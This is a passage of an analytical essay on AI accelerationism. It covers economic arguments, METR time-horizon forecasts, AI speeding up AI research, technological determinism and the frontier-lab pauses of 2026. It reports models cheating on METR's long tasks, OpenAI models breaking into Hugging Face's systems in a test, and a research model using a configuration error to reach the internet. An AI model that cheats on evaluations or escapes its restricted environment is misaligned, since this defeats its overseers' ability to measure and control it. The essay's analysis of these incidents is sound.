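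The latest figures are weaker for workers but hard to interpret. Hours worked outside farming rose by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.6%. Mutikani reported that the economy unexpectedly lost jobs in November, which economists treated as a blip. AI, higher interest rates and lower immigration are all possible causes of slow hiring.

### Cheaper goods, new jobs and redistribution

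Accelerationists have answers for people whose pay does not keep up, and the one Andreessen uses most is that AI will make things cheap. When technology lowers a price, he told Pethokoukis, it is "the equivalent of everybody getting a raise". This is sound economics, and GDP can understate the benefit because it misses much of the value people get from free services. But many households have not seen prices fall where they most need it. Andreessen remarked that a wall-sized television was on its way to costing a hundred dollars, while a four-year degree was on its way to a million.

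He blames stagnation and bureaucracy for the cost of education and health care. Economists also point to the Baumol effect, which deregulation would not remove. A school has to pay teachers enough to keep them from leaving for industries where machines have raised wages, even if each teacher still teaches the same number of children. AI may be able to change this where earlier machines could not, because it can tutor a child or help diagnose an illness. This is perhaps the best argument for expecting ordinary people to benefit, but it doesn't apply to housing in crowded cities, where land makes up much of the price.

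Andreessen also expects endless new jobs, because "human wants and needs are infinite". Past automation supports him, since people moved from farms to factories and then to offices. But endless wants guarantee only endless demand for goods and services. Employers will hire people to meet that demand if people are cheaper or better than AI, or if customers prefer a human being, as some do for a nurse or musician. We can only guess whether that preference could keep most of a country employed, and we can't find out from the history of earlier machines.

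O'Neill and colleagues reject growth as a goal. They argue that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met, and that growth increases the use of energy and materials faster than efficiency gains reduce it. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI under present arrangements to "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Their argument is strongest for rich countries. It is weaker as a reply to Andreessen on poor countries, where billions of people still lack essentials that higher output could provide.

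The remaining answer is redistribution, but people who expect great wealth from AI disagree about it. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land and paying the proceeds to every adult. In an economy several times its present size, even a modest tax could leave everyone better off, so long as the government could collect it from the owners of AI and voters kept enough power to insist on it. Hagy reported that Andreessen, too, had imagined an economy without labour that would benefit the whole population. But in his manifesto he accepts only a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would reduce its recipients to "zoo animals" kept by the state. Without such an income, most people would still depend on wages, and an AI able to produce the growth he predicts could also do their jobs.

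## The claim that AI will surpass humans

AI could deliver the growth Andreessen predicts only if it matched people at nearly everything, and many accelerationists say it will. They often treat three claims as one: that machines can in principle exceed humans at every intellectual task; that present methods, which train large neural networks on ever more data and compute, will produce such machines; and that this will happen within a few years. Someone can believe such machines are possible and still doubt that present methods will produce them, or expect them only in 2060.

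### Who expects what

The easiest part of the claim to defend is that AI could surpass humans. Brains are physical systems, and machines need not share their limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Machines could outperform people even if, as some philosophers hold, only living things can be truly intelligent. Law firms would want a machine that argued cases better than any lawyer, whether or not it understood the law.

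Altman asserts that present methods will produce AI that surpasses humans. In a September 2024 essay he gave as his reason that "deep learning worked", and he thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days". Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted that year that AI would be 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about a decade. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was more cautious. He guessed in March 2024 that within five years AI would do well on any test people could set it, but said that AGI in other senses might take much longer.

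People can be certain about what AI will eventually do without expecting it soon. The founders of Mechanize aim for "the full automation of the economy", but two of them, Erdil and Besiroglu, appeared in April 2025 on a podcast episode titled "AGI is still 30 years away".

Andreessen instead sees AI as a tool without goals, and he writes in his manifesto that "intelligent machines augment intelligent humans". This view is hard to reconcile with AI that is better than people at everything. Teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but once the programs were good enough, the person had nothing to add.

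### Why progress looks predictable

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in a text, and they measure how far off its predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that this error falls along a smooth curve as compute C grows:

error ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, because it multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it.

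Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If researchers find a way to reach the same error with a third of the compute, their existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Researchers call the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms "effective compute". If a company uses four times as much compute each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold annually.

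However, nobody can tell from an 11% cut in prediction error which jobs a model will be able to do. For that, accelerationists and their opponents both use a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

### How METR measures task length

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the analysts fit a curve to each model's results, which amounts to

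chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human expert needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks.

A horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes much faster. Such a horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a day of anyone's job, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can mark the answers. The people METR times are also more like new hires than staff who know the project.

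*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 the models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

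If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would be 40 × 2^(n/3.6) hours after n months. The table compares that rate with two slower ones from METR's earlier data, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 | Reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | 10 weeks | 2 years | mid-2028 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 7 weeks | 11 months | late 2028 |
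| 7 months (since 2019) | 3 weeks | 11 weeks | early 2030 |

This assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that METR measured the starting point correctly, and that each doubling is about as hard as the last.

The starting point matters least. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This uncertainty is a weakness in the data, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. At the latest rate, an error of that size in the starting point shifts the dates by only about four months.

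Some doublings of AI time horizons were harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through the easier range years ago, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this gives no reason to expect a slowdown now.

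Cheating is a bigger problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how attempts to cheat were scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a long-task score of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. At the latest rate, that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

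### What AI did in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence than any trend line that present methods can exceed people at some intellectual work. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, posed in 2002, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of complexity theory relied. In November it solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. Mathematicians also used AI that month to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

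These results dispose of one common argument, that a system trained on human writing can only imitate what people already know.

AI models improved remarkably fast on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but the standard scores are the fairer comparison with March.

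### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The forecasts that AI will surpass humans soonest rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Some also expect this process to widen a leading nation's advantage. The best evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

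Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

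Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that some of that evidence suggested growth might still be speeding up. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic's own public risk report had understated the acceleration. That makes exaggeration by the company less likely.

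Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks a doubling means more than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from it. Suppose chips and algorithms each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. If the total doubles while chips grow as before, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

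speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute),

and tripling the speed without extra compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If the acceleration feeds on itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This depends on an equation that generously assumes more labour can always make up for scarce compute, so 100 times the labour makes discovery ten times as fast. If experiments are a bottleneck of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous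 contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

### Where the models still fall short

Much of AI companies' recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but less well when success is hard to define or takes years to show, as in choosing what to research next.

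For METR's November update, researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These failures are the strongest present objection to predictions of superintelligence within a year or two, because good research depends on that kind of judgement. They are a weaker objection to present methods in general, because models also failed at most long programming tasks three years ago, and companies are working hard on ways to train judgement.

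AI also does worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizons (the length of task AI can complete) estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI's performance at real work would be only about 18 months behind the chart. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean the chart overstates both AI's current ability at real work and how fast it is improving.

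METR's tasks are all done on a computer, so they don't measure physical work. Robots also have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models have text. Slow progress in robotics would not refute a claim about intellectual tasks, but it would delay the full automation that Mechanize wants.

Compute and energy will also limit progress, though perhaps not soon. On Kaplan's curve, each further 11% cut in error takes ten times the compute, and no company can keep multiplying its spending by ten. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that electricity and chip production would allow training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. After that, growth in compute would probably have to slow, and more of the progress would have to come from better algorithms.

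### How earlier forecasts turned out

Optimists have a long record of predictions, most of them wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Musk's two-year deadline for AI to surpass the smartest human passed in April 2026. AI was by then better than most people at many things, but METR's tests of judgement show that it had not surpassed the smartest human in general.

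Recent forecasts of the next year's progress have instead been too low. At the start of 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra admitted within about a month that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. The horizon reached about 40 hours in November. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

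Forecasters have lately underestimated how well models would score on benchmarks, while also predicting too early a date for models to overtake people. Both errors make sense if benchmarks measure the parts of human work that are easiest to train models for.

### Whether the dispute is really about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they read the history of technology differently, not because they dispute technical facts. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think this is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini count Altman among the strong transformationalists, citing his 2021 description of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

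In their view, three questions that science cannot answer divide the camps: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Their best example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks a new technology always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and that we are near its middle. Modis has also been wrong, expecting in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72%, when in the United States it is now about 92%.

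The argument works well against claims of certainty, because METR's chart can't show where progress will stop. An S-curve and an exponential look alike early on, and METR warns that tiny differences in the data would put the eventual plateau in very different places.

This argument works less well against forecasts for the next few years. A prediction for 2028 requires only a reason to think that a seven-year trend will last two more years, not a theory of history since the Big Bang. Evidence can also settle more than Fisher and Severini allow. They cite Acemoglu's argument that a system that learns from people will not outperform them, but the proofs of 2026 have since refuted it for mathematics. Researchers can also test whether the same will happen with judgement, and METR has begun to do so.

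Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think it is coming will compete to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

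## The claim that AI development cannot be stopped

Many accelerationists think companies and governments can affect when AGI arrives, but that nobody can prevent it. Even if AGI arrives because powerful people expect it, they deny that those people could have decided against it. This is a claim about people and institutions, so it could be false even if accelerationists are right about everything machines can do.

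The claim rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices can barely alter. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest accelerationist version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at their company, Mechanize.

### The argument from the tech tree

Their argument begins with the way inventions depend on each other. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. Inventions therefore form a "tech tree", which people discover but do not design.

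As evidence, Barnett and colleagues point to inventors who reached the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues extend the pattern to AI. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

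Whole societies converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies eventually find.

They then consider technologies that people seem to have given up, and argue that restraint works only where a good substitute exists or the advantage comes slowly. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, but nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, so several countries built them. Human clones would need decades to grow up before they gave anyone an advantage. On this view, governments can only delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

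AI is such a technology, they argue, because it can raise output in every kind of work, and a nation that refused it would soon fall behind. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They see speed as the only remaining choice, and they favour hurrying because full automation would bring medical cures and abundance sooner.

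### What simultaneous invention proves

Simultaneous invention does show that individual inventors are replaceable. Suppose n teams work on a problem and each has a chance p of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 20 teams each have a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If one team gives up on principle, that falls only to 86%, so an engineer who refuses to work on AI can expect to change very little. But a law or treaty affects every team at once. If it cut each team's chance to 1%, the chance that any of them succeeded that year would fall to 18%. No single inventor could have stopped the telephone, but it doesn't follow that humanity couldn't have. Nobody in 1886 was trying to prevent the production of aluminium, so the case isn't evidence of what would have happened if governments had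 tried.

The evidence from separate societies is weaker still. Drago's *Technocalvinism* collects counterexamples. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never harnessed them to a vehicle. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. So the order and timing of inventions can vary by many centuries.

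These cases are weaker evidence about the present, when a government can read about a rival's breakthrough the same day. The Aztec case even supports the determinists' view. The Aztec empire fell within about two years, partly because Spain had steel, guns and ocean-going ships.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, reach a similar conclusion from physics. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* relies on Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how lifelike order can arise in matter. On their reading, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (a measure of disorder). Living things do this by copying themselves. Intelligent ones do it better because they can find new sources of energy, and a civilisation with powerful AI would do it better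 still. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe".

England's results are narrower. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he considered anything that copies itself at a rate g and whose copies fall back into their ingredients at a rate d. He showed that

g/d ≤ e^(q + s),

where q is the heat released in making one copy and s is the change in the system's internal entropy, both in suitable units. The formula sets a ceiling. Something that releases more heat can grow faster relative to its decay, but it need not, just as a higher speed limit doesn't make every car go faster. England later argued that when an outside source of energy drives matter, the matter tends towards arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed. But the likelihood of an arrangement also depends on how stable it is and how easily matter can reach it.

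Nothing in this work singles out intelligence. A forest fire releases stored energy much faster than a living forest does. After almost four billion years of evolution, plants make up about 80% of living matter by mass, and animals less than 1%. Jezos and bayeslord also switch from discussing matter that turns free energy into entropy to discussing civilisations that turn it into "utility", which is not a quantity in physics.

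Even if the tendency were real, it would not follow that people should help it along. Rivers tend to flood, and people build dykes to stop them. One reader answered the founders with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Jezos and bayeslord would also need to show that the outcome is good, and if they could show that, they would not need the thermodynamics. A tendency that works over billions of years is also no reason to build superintelligence in 2030 rather than in 2130.

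### Technologies that governments held back

History is a better test of determinism than physics, but the Mechanize essay's thesis is hard to test. Drago complains that it is unfalsifiable. If people never develop a technology, a determinist can always reply that it offered no decisive advantage. The complaint is fair, because Barnett and colleagues give no way to measure the advantage beforehand. A testable version might be that if several rich countries can build a technology that would give the first to build it a large military or economic edge within ten years, one of them will build it within twenty.

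Governments can restrain a technology by preventing it, delaying it, or changing its form, for instance by limiting who has it and what they use it for. The determinists mainly claim that governments cannot prevent a technology that offers a large advantage.

Human cloning comes closest to successful prevention. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce a child. Thirty years later there is no verified case of a cloned person, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Determinists reasonably reply that few governments were tempted, because a government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait about 25 years for the copy to become useful. Although cloning can't show whether restraint would survive a strong temptation, it shows that a ban can hold for a generation, which would be a very long delay for AI.

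The history of nuclear power supports the claim about substitutes. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany, with much the same knowledge and wealth, closed its last ones in 2023. It could do so because it had other sources of power. But governments can help create substitutes. Drago points out that renewable energy could compete with fossil fuels only after governments and investors had supported it through its unprofitable years.

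Ozone-depleting chemicals are a better example. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies cut back their search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it as a treaty came nearer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. When factories in eastern China secretly went back to making one of them, scientists detected it in air samples, and emissions later fell. AI is a harder case because a country that gave up advanced AI would need replacements for its many uses in medicine, software and war, while a company that replaces CFCs needs only one new coolant.

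Nuclear weapons are the determinists' best example. Governments failed to keep them from being built, but did a great deal to limit how many countries had them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and no country used one in war in the eight decades after 1945. The spread was easier to limit because reactors and uranium enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide.

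The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a bad precedent for any agreement on AI that depends on trust. The United States had renounced the weapons in 1969, and most countries have joined the treaty. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Most other governments complied, perhaps partly because germs are unreliable weapons and the great powers already had nuclear ones.

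The attempt to control encryption is the clearest failure. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues write that the policy collapsed within five years because the software spread over the internet. They add that officials prosecuted developers, but the best-known target, Phil Zimmermann, was investigated for three years and never charged. A file that one person can copy in seconds is almost impossible to control, and the same is true of open-weight models.

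Training a frontier model is different, because it takes a huge data centre with its own large supply of power. Stopping it today would not require the world government that Andreessen imagines watching every computer. But a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers as algorithms became more efficient. If their efficiency tripled each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need only about 1,200 in four years.

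The record therefore partly supports the determinists. In none of these cases did governments permanently prevent a technology that offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, and attempts to suppress nuclear weapons and encryption failed. But the record also includes delays of decades and large changes in who holds a technology and how they use it. Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", as if a delay hardly mattered. A delay of ten or twenty years would give people who want time to make AI safe most of what they are asking for.

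### How much competition decides

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe takes a middle position. He proposes that military and economic competition pushes technology along a predictable path. Societies that adopt effective technologies tend to defeat or outgrow those that do not, or their rivals copy them, so over centuries the world's surviving societies come to use similar tools. Over a decade in a single country, people have much more freedom to choose their technology, especially where competition is weak. Japan's rulers, for example, faced no rival in a position to punish them for isolation, so they kept out most foreigners and much foreign technology for two centuries, until American warships ended the policy in the 1850s.

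Dafoe's account is more convincing than Mechanize's because it explains when choices matter. Competition may force every large country to use AI, but it need not determine who owns the systems or how carefully developers test them, as long as caution puts a country at little disadvantage. Competition can also weaken if countries can inspect one another's data centres, since they then have less reason to fear being overtaken and more room to wait. Mechanize treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed, although the treaty on CFCs shows that it can improve.

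Even if a change is inevitable, how it happens can matter. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist compares the ways British colonies became independent. The British Empire was probably going to end whatever anyone did. But Canada and Australia gained power gradually, while millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands killed when India became independent. An economy run by AI could likewise arrive with or without time for voters and governments to prepare.

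Drago wants to use this freedom to favour AI that helps people over AI that replaces them. He proposes models loyal to a single user, which his own company, Workshop Labs, is developing, and powerful systems confined to one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 he could point out that autonomous agents worked badly, but that argument is weaker now that the best models can finish tasks that take a person a working week. Where replacing a worker is cheaper and customers do not mind, competition favours the robots in the Mechanize example. Subsidies or laws could still change which option is cheaper, as they did for solar power.

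### Whether belief in inevitability makes itself true

Drago's title compares the determinists to John Calvin, who taught that God decides before birth who will be saved, yet preached to win converts. Drago argues that if Mechanize's founders really thought full automation inevitable, they would not need to recruit anyone. This is not quite fair, because they believe the date can change even though the outcome is fixed, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a good reason to want it sooner.

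But if the timing of AI development is open, accelerationists have to show that sooner is better, and the claim that AI is inevitable does not prove this. Barnett and colleagues devote only a short section at the end of their essay to the question. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize answers that rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale. Perhaps they would do so again, but a government that had to rebuild its welfare system for people without wages might well want more time.

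Belief in inevitability can still change what happens. An engineer who thinks someone else will build the technology anyway has less reason to turn down the job, and a government that thinks so has less reason to negotiate. The Manhattan Project shows how long such a belief can influence people. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build one in time for the war. The Allies had good evidence of this by late 1944, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because of it.

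AI companies face the same difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he founded Anthropic to reduce the risks of a technology that many others could also build, and that he hoped a careful company would set an example for its rivals. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. If both are right, Anthropic, which was founded because others were going to build AI, has given them another reason to build it quickly.

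A self-fulfilling prophecy is not inevitable in the determinists' sense, because it would fail if enough people stopped believing it. In practice, though, they would have to stop at about the same time. A company that changed its mind alone would lose its place in the market and delay the technology only slightly, as with the one team out of 20.

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on frontier models, although no law forced them to. The table lists what they stopped.

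| Announced or reported | What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| August 18 | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold when announced | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September 25 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Its released products |
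| September 28 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Work on later models |
| November 30 | Anthropic: start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Current models and other research |

The August pause had two causes, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In July, during an internal test, the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company was already pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18. Smaller training runs continued while the largest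 stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework had committed it to pause development once a model reached the "Critical" threshold, which explains why it stopped when it did. A rule that OpenAI had written in advance thus changed its behaviour while competition pushed the other way. But the change was brief. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) shows that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

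The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access during training (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Before training resumed, OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

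During that pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI dropped that version for good but continued the series, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic postponed training that it had not yet begun. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has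 delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This rule applies directly to recursive self-improvement, though the wait is short.

These interruptions were small compared with the speed of progress. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 7% in 11 days, 9% in two weeks and 30% in six weeks. An interruption would have prevented that much growth only if it had stopped all progress everywhere, and none did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic's delay did not cover all of its research and development.

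The pauses refute the idea that competition makes all voluntary restraint impossible. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged that a six-week pause would do the company little harm. That explanation fits Dafoe's account, in which competitors remain free to make choices that don't put them far behind.

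For the same reason, the pauses cannot show that a long or worldwide stop is possible. The companies did not stop together. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require one, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui thought agreement could be difficult. To test whether such a stop is possible, the leading American and Chinese developers would have to stop at the same time, with some way to check that they had, and for long enough that each was strongly tempted to cheat.

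Even Amodei, who announced the six-week delay and wants governments to slow frontier AI development, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so his view of what is feasible depends partly on what China would agree to. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI's dangers. According to Condon, Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

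## The claim that development should not be constrained

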